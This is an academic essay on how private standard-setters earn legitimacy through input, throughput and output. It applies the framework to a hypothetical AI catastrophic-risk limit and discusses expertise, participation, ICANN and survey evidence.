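# Input, Output and Throughput Legitimacy as Tests of Private Standard-Setters, with Application to AI Risk Limits

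## Input, throughput and output legitimacy, and what an AI risk line is

Legitimacy is the quality that gives a body the right to make rules for other people. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), for example, treats it as a virtue of political institutions and their decisions. But private bodies also decide how companies report their profits, how much solvent vapour a factory worker may breathe and which timber may carry a green label. A private standard-setter is a non-state body that writes rules for others to follow, whether or not they later become law. Voters do not elect it and it usually cannot fine anyone, yet governments and firms often treat its rules as binding.

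Companies and expert groups have begun to draft risk lines for AI, meaning stated limits beyond which an activity must stop or become safer. A risk line might forbid releasing a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If a private body sets that limit, the people who would die from a mistake can fairly ask what entitled it to choose. Political scientists approach this question through three criteria: who has a say (input), how the body does its work (throughput) and whether the rules solve the problem (output).

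### Deserving obedience and getting it

The word "legitimacy" has two senses, and arguments go wrong when people confuse them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define both in terms of a right to rule. A body has normative legitimacy if it has that right by some stated moral standard, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. Two people can agree on how many citizens trust the World Trade Organization and still disagree about whether it deserves that trust.

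A right to rule gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply, which hold whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who has promised to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the rules that seem pointless. This is a demanding test for private standards, because a factory manager who adopts an exposure limit only after checking the toxicology and agreeing with it is just taking advice. The manager would be recognising the issuing body's authority if he or she adopted the limit because that body issued it.

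Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as a lower standard than justice, because people disagree too much about justice to make it a condition of legitimacy, and progress towards justice requires working institutions. A body can therefore be legitimate and flawed, in which case its critics should try to reform it rather than abolish it. Buchanan and Keohane also set aside pure coordination. Once a country has settled which side of the road to drive on, most people follow the rule out of self-interest, so no question of legitimacy arises. Many private standards, such as those for screw threads, are close to pure coordination. Limits on danger differ because, wherever the limit falls, some people bear more risk or a heavier burden than they would have chosen.

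Buchanan and Keohane's account should be applied to private standard-setters with caution, because it concerns organisations whose design and major actions need the consent of states. Private standard-setters often lack even that consent.

Legitimacy in the sociological sense depends on what people believe, which is a matter of fact but hard to measure. Fritz Scharpf, the political scientist at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne who supplied two of the three criteria, explains why in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (2007). He argues that legitimacy matters most where a rule goes against someone's interests and that person could easily evade it. Opinion polls record beliefs that are only loosely connected with behaviour, and compliance figures are inconclusive because people also comply out of fear of punishment. The problem with compliance figures is acute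 for private standards, since a firm may follow one because an insurer or a large customer insists, while having no respect for the body that wrote it. Survey researchers have tried to measure the beliefs directly. *Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance* (2023) tested a questionnaire with two items each for input, throughput and output, using short invented scenarios and a total sample of 4,583. A high score on such a questionnaire would be good evidence that people accept the body, but not that the body had earned their acceptance.

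### By the people and for the people

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to give two reasons why people should feel morally bound by collective decisions that go against their own wishes. The first is that, in government by the people, binding decisions come from the authentic preferences of those who must live under them, so people who comply are in effect obeying themselves. The second is that government for the people serves the common interest, because a body with real powers can deal with problems that people could not solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

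Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy as early as 1970, though later writers often take the distinction from Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999). For a private standard-setter, input legitimacy is the rightfulness a rule gains because those it affects, or their representatives, had a say in it, and output legitimacy is what it gains by solving the problem that prompted it.

Output legitimacy requires more than effectiveness. Scharpf also gives it a negative half, which consists of safeguards that keep those in power from oppressing minorities or serving "the special interests of office holders and their clienteles". In a state, courts and constitutional rights provide these safeguards. A private body would fail on this half if its rules worked well but mainly benefited the companies that fund it.

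The two kinds of legitimacy can conflict. Deciding by consensus gives a rule strong input legitimacy, because people who agreed to it have little reason to object. But when interests are opposed, seeking consensus may produce no effective rule. Majority voting gets more done, but Scharpf argues that it justifies the result to the losers only if the majority gives some weight to their welfare, and that this depends on a strong sense of common identity. A worldwide committee of manufacturers, scientists and campaigners does not obviously share such an identity.

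Lincoln's remaining phrase, government *of* the people, raises the question of who the people are. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, though nobody there had authorised the bank to set them. The problem is worse for dangerous technology. If a company in California misjudges a model that can help with weapons, the victims may live anywhere, and almost none of them will have had a vote on the company's rules or California's laws.

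Scharpf doubted that private associations could govern much on their own. Professional bodies and unions may run themselves democratically, but their power over members rests on voluntary compliance or operates "in the shadow of the state", with public law to fall back on. In Scharpf (2003), *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, so policies that interfere significantly with life, liberty or property require stronger arguments than policies that leave nearly everyone better off. A limit on the chance of mass death plainly requires some of the strongest arguments.

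### What happens between input and output

A body may meet both of Scharpf's criteria, with the right people involved and good results, and still lie about its evidence or give contracts to friends. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, proposed a third criterion for the "black box" between the demands that go in and the policies that come out. Throughput legitimacy, as she called it, is the rightfulness a rule gains from the way a body makes it. Schmidt describes it as governance *with* the people, adding to Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people", and divides it into efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

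Efficacy means that the process runs competently and without waste. It is easily confused with effectiveness, which is part of output legitimacy and means that the resulting policy works. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, points out that a slow, clumsy procedure sometimes yields a good policy and that an efficient one can yield a useless policy.

*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) gives the fullest definitions of the remaining parts. Accountability requires a decision-maker to give information to a forum, discuss it there and face possible rewards or sanctions. The European Central Bank explains its decisions to the European Parliament, but Schmidt and Wood call this accountability thin because the bank need not respond to the members' concerns and the Parliament cannot punish it. Transparency means that outsiders can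 see the decisions and the process behind them. It does not ensure accountability, since a body may publish everything without risking sanctions. Openness is the opportunity outside groups have to reach the decision-makers. Inclusiveness is the breadth and balance of the groups that do reach them. A consultation open to everyone can still be badly unbalanced if only industry can afford to send people.

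These parts sometimes conflict. Schmidt and Wood describe the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, as deliberately opaque, mainly because it feared that disclosure would alert the markets and hurt the countries it was trying to help. A body that tests AI models for weapons skills would face a similar choice, because a full account of the tests might teach readers how to make weapons.

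Schmidt's account of how the three criteria interact is the most useful part of her theory, but also the part with the weakest evidence. Input and output can compensate for each other. Citizens may tolerate having had little say if the policy works well, and they may stand by a mediocre policy that they chose themselves. Good throughput, meaning good procedure, cannot make up for bad results or for shutting people out, but corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure can discredit a body's results and its claim to represent anyone. Schmidt's European example is the Santer Commission, which resigned in 1999 amid charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. One commissioner, Edith Cresson, had signed a large contract for her dentist to do research on HIV. The scandal obscured the Commission's work on the euro and on enlargement, and it strengthened the case of those who already thought the European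 Union undemocratic.

Cases like this one, or Watergate, which Schmidt also cites, show that procedural failure can wreck a reputation. Because they were chosen for that outcome, we cannot use them to estimate how often a body follows poor procedure without damaging its reputation. They also concern only public perception, or sociological legitimacy. The asymmetry still has some merit as a moral claim, because an honest, well-documented process does not justify imposing a harmful rule on people who had no say in it.

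Scholars also disagree about how far input and output legitimacy can compensate for each other. Schmidt reports a common view that one can offset the other. Scharpf accepts that trade-offs exist but denies that success on one dimension can fully replace what is missing on another. The disagreement matters for technical bodies, which usually defend their narrow membership by arguing that their rules work.

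### Does throughput let technocrats off too lightly?

In *The limits of proceduralism* (2019), Jens Steffek grants that throughput may enrich the existing types of legitimacy, but he finds its borders fuzzy and thinks it has done some harm. His stronger, political objection is that throughput lends itself to "apologetic uses" when scholars apply it as a made-to-measure standard for technocratic bodies that no majority controls. Such a body cannot offer elections, but it can offer minutes, consultations and codes of conduct, so a theory that counts these as a separate kind of legitimacy gives it a test it can pass. In passages that Schmidt and Wood quote, Steffek adds that procedural standards do not prompt fundamental questions about political institutions. He also doubts that popular anger at the European Union, which was about migration and economic stagnation, has much to do with procedure.

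Schmidt and Wood reply that Steffek expects too much of throughput legitimacy. They say they always meant good procedure to complement decent input and output rather than replace either. They add that researchers can use the criterion to criticise institutions. Their examples include a study by Sandra Kröger, which found that anti-poverty and environmental groups in Brussels were structurally remote from the people they speak for, and one by David Coen and Alexander Katsaitis, which found that think tanks dominated the witness lists of European Parliament committees.

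Schmidt's reply answers the criticism of the concept better than the criticism of its use. Even if Schmidt says that procedure is no substitute for participation, a technocratic body can still use it as one. Schmidt warns that officials may assume good procedure makes up for absent citizens or even for bad results. Iusmen and Boswell give an example in *The Dilemmas of Pursuing ‘Throughput Legitimacy’ through Participatory Mechanisms*, which describes the European Commission's attempt to bring civil society into its policy process as a classic instance of "window dressing". The sensible course is to keep throughput as a criterion but score it separately from input and output. If a body publishes every draft but gives the people at risk no part in the decision, its good throughput does not make up for its poor input.

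### A checklist for private bodies

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments, above all the European Union. Private bodies have no electorate and often no territory, so the ideas had to be adapted to fit them. Mena and Palazzo (2012) did so in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, which covers organisations that give companies, civil society and other groups a part in writing social and environmental rules. They start from deliberative democracy, the view associated with Jürgen Habermas that decisions earn legitimacy through public reasoning among those concerned, and derive four input criteria and three output criteria, each with proposed measures.

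| Criterion | Side | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Input | Do the people whom the issue affects take part? | Number of different groups in the highest decision-making organ |
| Procedural fairness | Input | Does each group have a real voice in decisions? | Share of groups with a vote or veto |
| Consensual orientation | Input | Does the body promote agreement? | How often the minutes show someone changing their mind after an argument |
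| Transparency | Input | Can outsiders see how the body decides and how firms perform? | Publication of decision procedures and monitoring results |
| Coverage | Output | How many of the rule's targets comply? | Share of firms or of production under the rules |
| Efficacy | Output | Do the rules fit the problem? | Comparison with independent experts' requirements; change in the problem itself |
| Enforcement | Output | Does anyone check compliance and punish breaches? | Type of monitoring; existence of sanctions |

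The paper's examples show why inclusion and procedural fairness need separate rows. The EU Water Initiative, which aimed to improve water supply in sub-Saharan Africa, involved European participants but too few from the African countries most short of water. The Kimberley Process, which regulates trade in diamonds, included companies and civil society but only consulted them, while governments made the decisions. More inclusion can also reduce output legitimacy. When companies, unions, universities and campaigners discussed a code of conduct for what became the Fair Labor Association, they could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the campaigners walked out.

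The output measures vary in quality. Coverage is easy to count. Mena and Palazzo compare two forest labels by the area they certified at the start of 2011, which was 131 million hectares for one and 72 million for the other. These figures measure each scheme's reach but don't measure the condition of the trees. Efficacy, the most important measure, is also the hardest to collect.

Mena and Palazzo count the presence of affected people as input, but they also include procedural qualities, such as transparency and fair deliberation, that Schmidt would count as throughput. Under their two-part scheme, a body of specialists with faultless procedures could get a fair input score without including any affected people. Schmidt's scheme prevents that, but it limits input to electoral politics and treats consultation with organised interests as throughput, so most private bodies would have no input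 at all. Schmidt (2010), in the working paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, conceded that the borders can look "a bit fuzzy" at this point. For private bodies, a practical dividing line is power over the decision. A vote, a veto or the right to choose the voters counts as input, and a chance to comment counts as throughput.

With that settled, a judgement on any private standard-setter needs answers to the following questions.

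1. Input: who votes on the rule or picks those who do, and which of the people it affects have no part in the decision?
2. Throughput: does the body publish its evidence, drafts and reasons, does it hear a balanced range of outsiders, and can anyone demand an explanation and impose a consequence?
3. Throughput: has incompetence, bias or a conflict of interest damaged the work?
4. Output: how many of the rule's targets follow it, and who checks?
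5. Output: has the harm fallen, and would anyone be able to tell if it had not?

### Three decisions inside one risk line

Question 5 is especially difficult for AI, and a hypothetical rule helps show where. Suppose a private body announces that no company may release a model that raises the yearly probability of a man-made epidemic killing 10,000 people above 1 in 10,000. Under the rule, a model crosses the line once it can guide a person without laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Testers will conclude that it can if at least 20 of 100 untrained volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for the task using the model.

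This looks like one technical rule in increasing detail. It contains three decisions of different kinds.

How much risk to tolerate is a value choice. The tolerable-risk level is the expected harm that a risk line treats as acceptable, which here is 10,000 deaths multiplied by an annual probability of 1/10,000, or one expected death a year. No experiment can show that this figure is right. That depends on what people get in return for the danger, whether those who benefit are also those exposed, and whether a small chance of 10,000 deaths at once is worse than one certain death every year. Reasonable people disagree about that last comparison, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

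Which capability would produce that much risk is a causal estimate. It yields a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. In its simplest form the estimate is a product:

yearly probability ≈ attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success becomes an epidemic

If ten people a year would try, and one success in ten would lead to an epidemic, the chance of success per attempt must be no more than 1 in 10,000 to keep the yearly probability of an epidemic at or below 1 in 10,000. If only one person a year would try, the ceiling rises to 1 in 1,000. The body could easily be wrong about the number of would-be attackers by a factor of ten, which would make the threshold wrong by the same factor. Unlike the tolerable level of risk, this number is a matter of fact, but the evidence for it may be poor.

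How to measure the capability is mostly a technical matter. If 20 of 100 volunteers succeed, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 13% and 29%, and a larger trial would narrow the range. Specialists can also argue about whether the stand-in task is easier than the real one. But the choice of pass mark depends on values, because someone has to decide which mistake is worse. Setting it at 10 volunteers would hold up more harmless models, and setting it at 30 would let more dangerous ones through.

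A body may well publish only the capability threshold and the test. These still imply a tolerable-risk level, so anyone who accepts the threshold also accepts an amount of danger that has not been stated. Good throughput would mean publishing each decision with its own reasons. Input matters most for the tolerable-risk level, where the people exposed have as much standing as the virologists, unless expertise can itself confer the authority to choose for them.

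### What a decade without disaster can prove

If the body adopts its line and no epidemic comes in the next ten years, that will be very little statistical evidence that the rule works, although its defenders will say it does.

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster in any one year, and assume for simplicity that it stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that the record has not ruled out at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

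*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 10 this gives 0.259. Even with a yearly risk of almost 26%, a decade would pass without an event one time in twenty. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) years without an event, which is about 29,960. For long records, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of years without an event.

| Years without an event | Upper bound on yearly probability (95% confidence) |
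|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Other evidence may give good reason to think the true risk is far below 26%, but the quiet years add almost no support for that belief. Compare a good line that holds the annual risk to 1 in 10,000 with a careless one that lets it reach 1 in 100. A decade would be quiet 99.9% of the time under the good line and about 90% of the time under the careless one. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would, after ten quiet years, put the probability of the good line at about 52 or 53%.

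Counting companies separately does not fix the argument. Twenty independent companies with ten clean years each make 200 company-years, which lowers the bound to about 1.5% a year per company. But the public is exposed to all twenty companies at once, and their combined risk is the same 26%. Assuming a constant *p* also favors the argument, because AI models grow more capable, and a quiet year with a weak model is poor evidence about the next year with a strong one.

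A disaster would be far more informative. If the body claimed an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of a disaster within the first decade would be only 0.1%, so the claim would be hard to sustain if one occurred. Output evidence can therefore discredit such a risk line fairly quickly, though only after terrible harm, and cannot confirm it within any useful time.

Some output evidence remains. Inspectors can count how many companies follow the rule and check whether anyone punishes those that do not, which are Mena and Palazzo's coverage and enforcement. Near misses are more frequent than disasters and may provide some information about them. To measure efficacy, Mena and Palazzo propose checking whether the problem improves and comparing the rule with the requirements of independent experts. Only the comparison is possible here, and it tests the experts' rule against the opinion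 of other experts.

Good results can excuse a private body's narrow membership only if people can see those results, and they cannot when the body sets a limit on rare catastrophes. Schmidt and Wood hold that throughput is indispensable precisely where output is indeterminate in the short term, but they also hold that it cannot replace output or input. A body that sets such a limit therefore has to justify its choice of tolerable risk mainly by who took part in choosing it.

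## Whether expertise or participation gives a private body the right to make rules

Private standard-setters usually defend their authority by citing their members' expertise. A committee of toxicologists can claim to judge solvents better than a factory manager, and virologists can make a similar claim about how much an AI model would help an attacker. The rival defence is that the people affected by a rule helped to make it. Surveys offer some evidence of which defence people accept, but whether either gives a body the right to be obeyed is a moral question.

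### The argument from expertise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the most careful version of this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his "service conception", an authority exists to help people do what they already have good reason to do. It has authority over someone if that person would follow those reasons better by treating its directives as binding than by deciding alone. Raz later added that acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker who chose better spouses than people choose for themselves would still have no authority over whom they marry.

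For a private body that sets a risk line for AI, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI company already has reason not to expose the public to excessive danger.
2. The body's specialists judge better than the company which models would do so.
3. The company will therefore act better on that reason if it follows the body's limit than if it relies on its own judgement.
4. Getting the limit right is more important than letting each company decide for itself.
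5. So the body has authority over the company.

Following the limit has to mean following it even when the company disagrees. Suppose the company misjudges one model in ten and the body misjudges one in fifty. If the company obeys only when it agrees, it still acts on its own judgement, and its error rate stays at one in ten. It can reduce that rate to one in fifty only by letting the body's judgement replace its own, which Raz calls pre-emption.

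Few people would deny that a company has reason to avoid endangering the public, or that its wish to decide for itself matters little when the danger falls on strangers. It is harder to show that the specialists judge better than the company does. This also has to be shown for each company separately, because on Raz's account authority varies with what the subject knows. Raz accepted that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, an AI company that understands its own models better than any outside committee could say that it owes the committee no deference. The best reply is that the company also has money at stake, so a committee that knows somewhat less but has nothing to sell may still make fewer mistakes. The committee's authority would then come partly from its independence, which is a matter of throughput.

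### Knowing better and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing more than others does not give someone authority over them without some further justification. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a cardiologist may know exactly what a neighbor should eat. If the neighbor ignores the cardiologist's advice, he is being foolish but has not disobeyed anyone, because medical expertise does not put the cardiologist in charge of him.

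Estlund requires a justification for power to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Claims to expertise tend to fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and suspect that any group chosen for its knowledge will also share some bias. That suspicion is fair in AI, where many of the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that sell them.

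Raz's defenders can answer the cardiologist example. The condition about deciding for oneself protects the neighbour because his diet is his own business, but it does not protect a company that wants to risk other people's lives. Estlund also allows that authority can sometimes bind people who never agreed to it. If a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured, the passenger would be wrong to refuse. An AI company that refused any outside limit on risk might be in a similar position.

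The argument from expertise, then, is a fairly strong justification for the authority of the body that sets the risk limit over the company, but it does much less to justify the body's decisions to the public. Raz's test is whether the people who receive directives would act better by following them. The people who would die in an epidemic receive no directives from the body. It decides how much danger others may impose on them, and it cannot justify that decision by showing that the company reasons better with its help.

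### Questions that science cannot answer

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, identified a different limit to expertise in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He called questions trans-scientific if people can put them to science but science cannot answer them. Some are questions of fact that only an impossible experiment could answer. Weinberg calculated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to detect whether a small dose of radiation raises their mutation rate by half a per cent. Another of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, because nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years and count the failures. Other questions are trans-scientific because they depend on values, such as which research most deserves public money.

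Many limits on danger, such as radiation dose limits, combine an estimate of harm with a judgement about how much harm to accept. The AI risk line described earlier did too, and the specialists' claim to know better is stronger for some parts of it than for others. Other people should normally defer to them on how to run the trial with volunteers. No available experiment can settle how many people a year would try to start an epidemic. Specialists may still guess better than anyone else, but they lack a record of successful predictions, which is the usual evidence that deferring to someone is worthwhile. A virologist has no special knowledge of whether one expected death a year is acceptable.

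Weinberg thought that scientists should tell the public where the science ends, and that political argument, open to non-scientists, should take over from there. This is hard for a private committee whose standing depends on appearing scientific, because if it admits that its most important number is a value choice, people may ask why a committee of scientists should make it.

### A say for those affected

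The alternative is to give the choice to the people who will bear its consequences. Medieval lawyers took from Roman law the maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl restated the idea in *After the Revolution?* (1970) as the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. One reason for the principle is that decision-makers tend to neglect people who have no part in the decision. Another is that imposing a serious risk on other adults without asking them disrespects their judgement about their own lives, even if the risk turns out to be small.

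It is hard to decide who is affected by a standard. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) uses the history of the shipping container, which shows how far the effects of a technical rule can spread. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body that sets many of the world's technical standards, settled on containers 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet long. The companies that had pioneered container shipping used lengths of 24 and 35 feet, so they faced heavy conversion costs. Dockworkers lost far more. Their employment in Manhattan fell by 91% between 1963 and 1976 as shipping moved to Port Newark and Port Elizabeth. Cheap container transport later helped to shift factory work between continents. The committee's choice of lengths was only one cause of these changes, but containers could hardly have spread so far without a common size.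 When the committee met, nobody could have listed everyone who would be affected.

Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that even perfect foresight would not let a body use this principle to choose its participants in advance, because who is affected depends on what the body decides, and what it decides depends on who takes part. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone in the world. Being affected may also not be enough to entitle someone to a say. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman choosing a husband from four suitors. Her choice greatly affects the three she rejects, but they have no right to vote on it.

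Some theorists prefer a narrower principle that gives a say only to people a rule binds. It works tolerably well for the laws of a state but would work badly for a private limit on AI. The limit binds the companies, so they would get the votes, and the people it is supposed to protect would get none.

The wider principle is easier to apply to a limit on catastrophic risk than it was to containers. An epidemic could reach anyone, so everyone has a stake, and the stakes are roughly equal because each is a person's life. Nozick's example of a woman who turns down a suitor does not count against giving everyone a voice, because the suitor had no right to what she refused him, whereas people do have some claim not to be exposed to a deadly disease. But billions of people would need representatives, and private bodies are often bad at finding them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and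 Numbers (ICANN), a private body that coordinates the internet's domain names, reserves a place in its structure for ordinary internet users, of whom there were about 4.7 billion in 2020. Jongen and Scholte (2021) point out in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* that the people who fill that place choose themselves and have little systematic contact with the wider public.

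Another weakness of participation is that a fair vote on a question of fact can produce a wrong answer. Members of the public have a strong claim to decide how much danger to tolerate, but a weak claim to decide how many volunteers a trial needs. Expertise and participation therefore conflict only if one group has to make the whole rule. A private body could have its scientists run the tests and estimate the danger, and let people with some credible link to those exposed decide how much risk is tolerable. If the scientists decide that too, the body has no more authority on the question than any other small group.

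### How private rule-makers win acceptance

*Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), by the political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore, describes how private schemes such as forest certification gain authority in practice. These schemes get no power from the state and work by persuading buyers to prefer certified goods. Bernstein and Cashore divide the schemes' growth into three phases. In the first, a few firms join because it pays, perhaps by winning a customer or ending a boycott. In the second, the scheme tries to recruit the rest of the industry, and comes under pressure both to weaken its rules to attract firms and to tighten them to keep its environmental supporters. In the third, firms and campaigners come to treat the scheme as the proper place to settle their disagreements, and they accept decisions that go against them. Bernstein and Cashore use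 the term political legitimacy only for this third phase.

Membership figures alone cannot show which phase a scheme has reached. AI companies' response to a limit that delayed a profitable model would be more informative.

In Bernstein (2011), *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance*, what a body must do to reach the last phase depends on the norms that already prevail in its issue area. For example, a closed committee of specialists would meet more resistance in environmental politics than in finance, which has a less participatory tradition.

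A single body may also have to satisfy several audiences. Julia Black, a scholar of regulation at the London School of Economics, argued in a 2008 article on regulatory regimes with many centres of power that each audience applies its own standard of legitimacy, and that winning over one can alienate another. A body that sets limits for AI would soon face this problem. Companies would want confidentiality for their unreleased models, while campaigners would want publication. Governments might want a veto, and granting one could make scientists stop seeing the body as independent. Black argued that better communication will not remove such conflicts, because the demands are incompatible. The body has to disappoint someone, and it will be tempted to choose the people it depends on least. These are often the people exposed to the danger, who neither fund the body nor decide whether to adopt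 its rules.

Private bodies have changed how they justify their right to make rules. In *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, Dingwerth (2017) found that the pioneering sustainability standard-setters of the 1990s stressed democratic credentials such as inclusive membership and open procedures. They were a new kind of organisation and nobody had asked them to make rules, so they had to explain why they should be allowed to. Later bodies for palm oil, cotton and sugar cane said less about representation and more about results. By then private regulation was familiar, and newcomers no longer had to defend the whole idea of it.

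Dingwerth also found that private bodies say less about democracy where governments have already agreed on a goal. An environmental research institute and a business association created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules for counting emissions. They could justify it by their technical skill because it served the aims of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Dingwerth calls this the state prerogative, meaning that where public rules exist, private bodies justify themselves by their contribution to those rules. The evidence supports a tendency at most, because it comes from a comparison of websites, reports and earlier case studies that Dingwerth describes as a "very rough survey".

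The Greenhouse Gas Protocol could take its goal from a treaty negotiated by governments. A private body setting a risk limit for AI could do the same only if a public authority had first stated how much risk was tolerable. Everyone shares the goal of preventing catastrophe, but that goal does not specify whether the tolerable annual chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so it gives neither number public backing.

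ISO provides a larger test of how subject matter affects these justifications, because it has expanded from technical standards into social ones such as ISO 26000, on social responsibility. Bjørkholt (2026), in *Legitimation Strategies of Transnational Private Institutions*, analysed ISO's full portfolio and found that ISO sought legitimacy in systematically different ways for standards on societal matters and those on physical matters. In the earlier thesis, Bjørkholt argued that democratic justification is becoming more essential for private bodies as they take on social questions.

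Dingwerth and Bjørkholt compare different things, though their results look opposite. Dingwerth compared older bodies with newer ones in a field that had grown used to private rules, while Bjørkholt followed one organisation into subjects where its technical reputation counted for less. Both found that the issue affects how a body justifies its authority. An AI risk limit falls on both sides of Bjørkholt's division because it includes both a laboratory test and a decision about other people's lives. A body that presented the whole limit as a technical standard could avoid much of the pressure to justify itself democratically, but it would have no better claim to choose the level of risk.

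### What members of the public accept

Survey experiments can show which features of a rule-making body raise people's confidence in it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some respondents read one sentence praising an international organisation before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group gave a rating without reading anything. The sentences were about the United Nations' work on military conflict, its work on climate change, or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Because respondents were assigned at random, a difference in average confidence can be attributed to the sentence.

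All six kinds of praise raised confidence when Dellmuth and colleagues pooled the three areas. They sorted the six into democratic, technocratic and fair qualities of procedure and performance, but the table matches them with input, throughput and output.

| What respondents read about the organisation | Closest criterion | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries have an equal say | Input | 0.256 |
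| It holds its meetings in public | Throughput | 0.425 |
| It responds on time | Throughput | 0.460 |
| Its actions are effective | Output | 0.368 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Output | 0.383 |
| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | Output | 0.528 |

Equal say had the smallest effect, but this seems to be only weak evidence against participation. The sentence described a say for countries, and an American or a German may not welcome a rule that gives every small state the same weight as their own. No sentence mentioned a say for the respondents themselves. The exact ranking is also unreliable. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the four results between 0.368 and 0.460 are practically indistinguishable.

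The effects are modest, about a quarter to half a point on an eleven-point scale. Dellmuth and colleagues think that repeated exposure in real life would have more influence than a single sentence, and they note that the largest effect is about as big as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. When they looked at each area separately, five of the six sentences had a statistically significant effect for the IMF, two for the UN's work on military conflict and none for its work on climate. One explanation they offer is that people demand more from a body with more power, and the IMF has far more power over governments than the UN's climate body. Another is that respondents knew less about the IMF, so new information changed their views more.

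A second experiment made respondents trade one quality against another. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019), in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, surveyed 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In a summary of the work, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), *Why it's not just about the outcome*, they describe the task. Each respondent saw three pairs of imaginary commissions that would plan a new underground line, and picked one from each pair. The commissions varied at random in five ways:

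- who sat on them: elected members, delegates of local government or independent experts
- whether all their documents and negotiations were public, or only the final decisions
- how far they exceeded the budget
- whether they decided by majority or unanimously
- whether their decisions needed the approval of local authorities

Respondents cared most about results. A commission that exceeded its budget by no more than 10% was almost 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that exceeded it by 20–30%. Membership and openness had smaller effects, which did not depend on how well the commission performed. This contradicts the theory of "stealth democracy", which holds that people care about procedure only when things go wrong. Respondents preferred elected members to independent experts. When the commission could act without anyone else's approval, they cared somewhat more about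 who its members were, but no more about openness.

That last result fits Dellmuth and colleagues' power-based explanation. Both suggest that people will tolerate a committee of specialists that gives advice, but will ask for more say once its decisions are final. A private AI standard might make that shift without any change to its text if a law or a large customer made it compulsory.

People will also give up some participation for results. In *Do voters support democracy at all costs?*, Werner and Snagovsky ran a similar experiment in Australia and the United Kingdom. Voters valued both democratic norms and getting the policies they wanted, but were willing to give up some democracy for those policies.

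None of these experiments asked about limits on rare disasters. Respondents could see that one commission had overspent, or read as a fact that the UN's actions were effective. No honest body could give them equivalent information about a risk limit, because ten years without a disaster would provide almost no evidence of whether the limit worked. People may rely mainly on results when they can see them, but it is unclear what they would rely on otherwise. They might turn to procedure and representation, or believe whichever body sounded most confident.

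### Confidence inside and outside ICANN

ICANN is a useful case because it is a private rule-maker with worldwide effects and has spent two decades trying to include those it affects. In 2018 and 2019, Jongen and Scholte interviewed 467 insiders (board members, staff, and participants from business, civil society, governments and technical groups) and 62 outsiders who were active in internet governance but took no part in ICANN. On a scale from 0 to 4, average confidence in ICANN was 3.11 among staff, 3.00 among board members, 2.45 among participants and 2.18 among outsiders.

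Confidence in ICANN thus fell with distance from its centre. A separate survey of 860 political and social leaders found moderate confidence among those with an opinion, but almost half gave no rating. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because too few people have heard of ICANN. Most people affected by its rules therefore have no view of its legitimacy, so their silence cannot be taken as consent.

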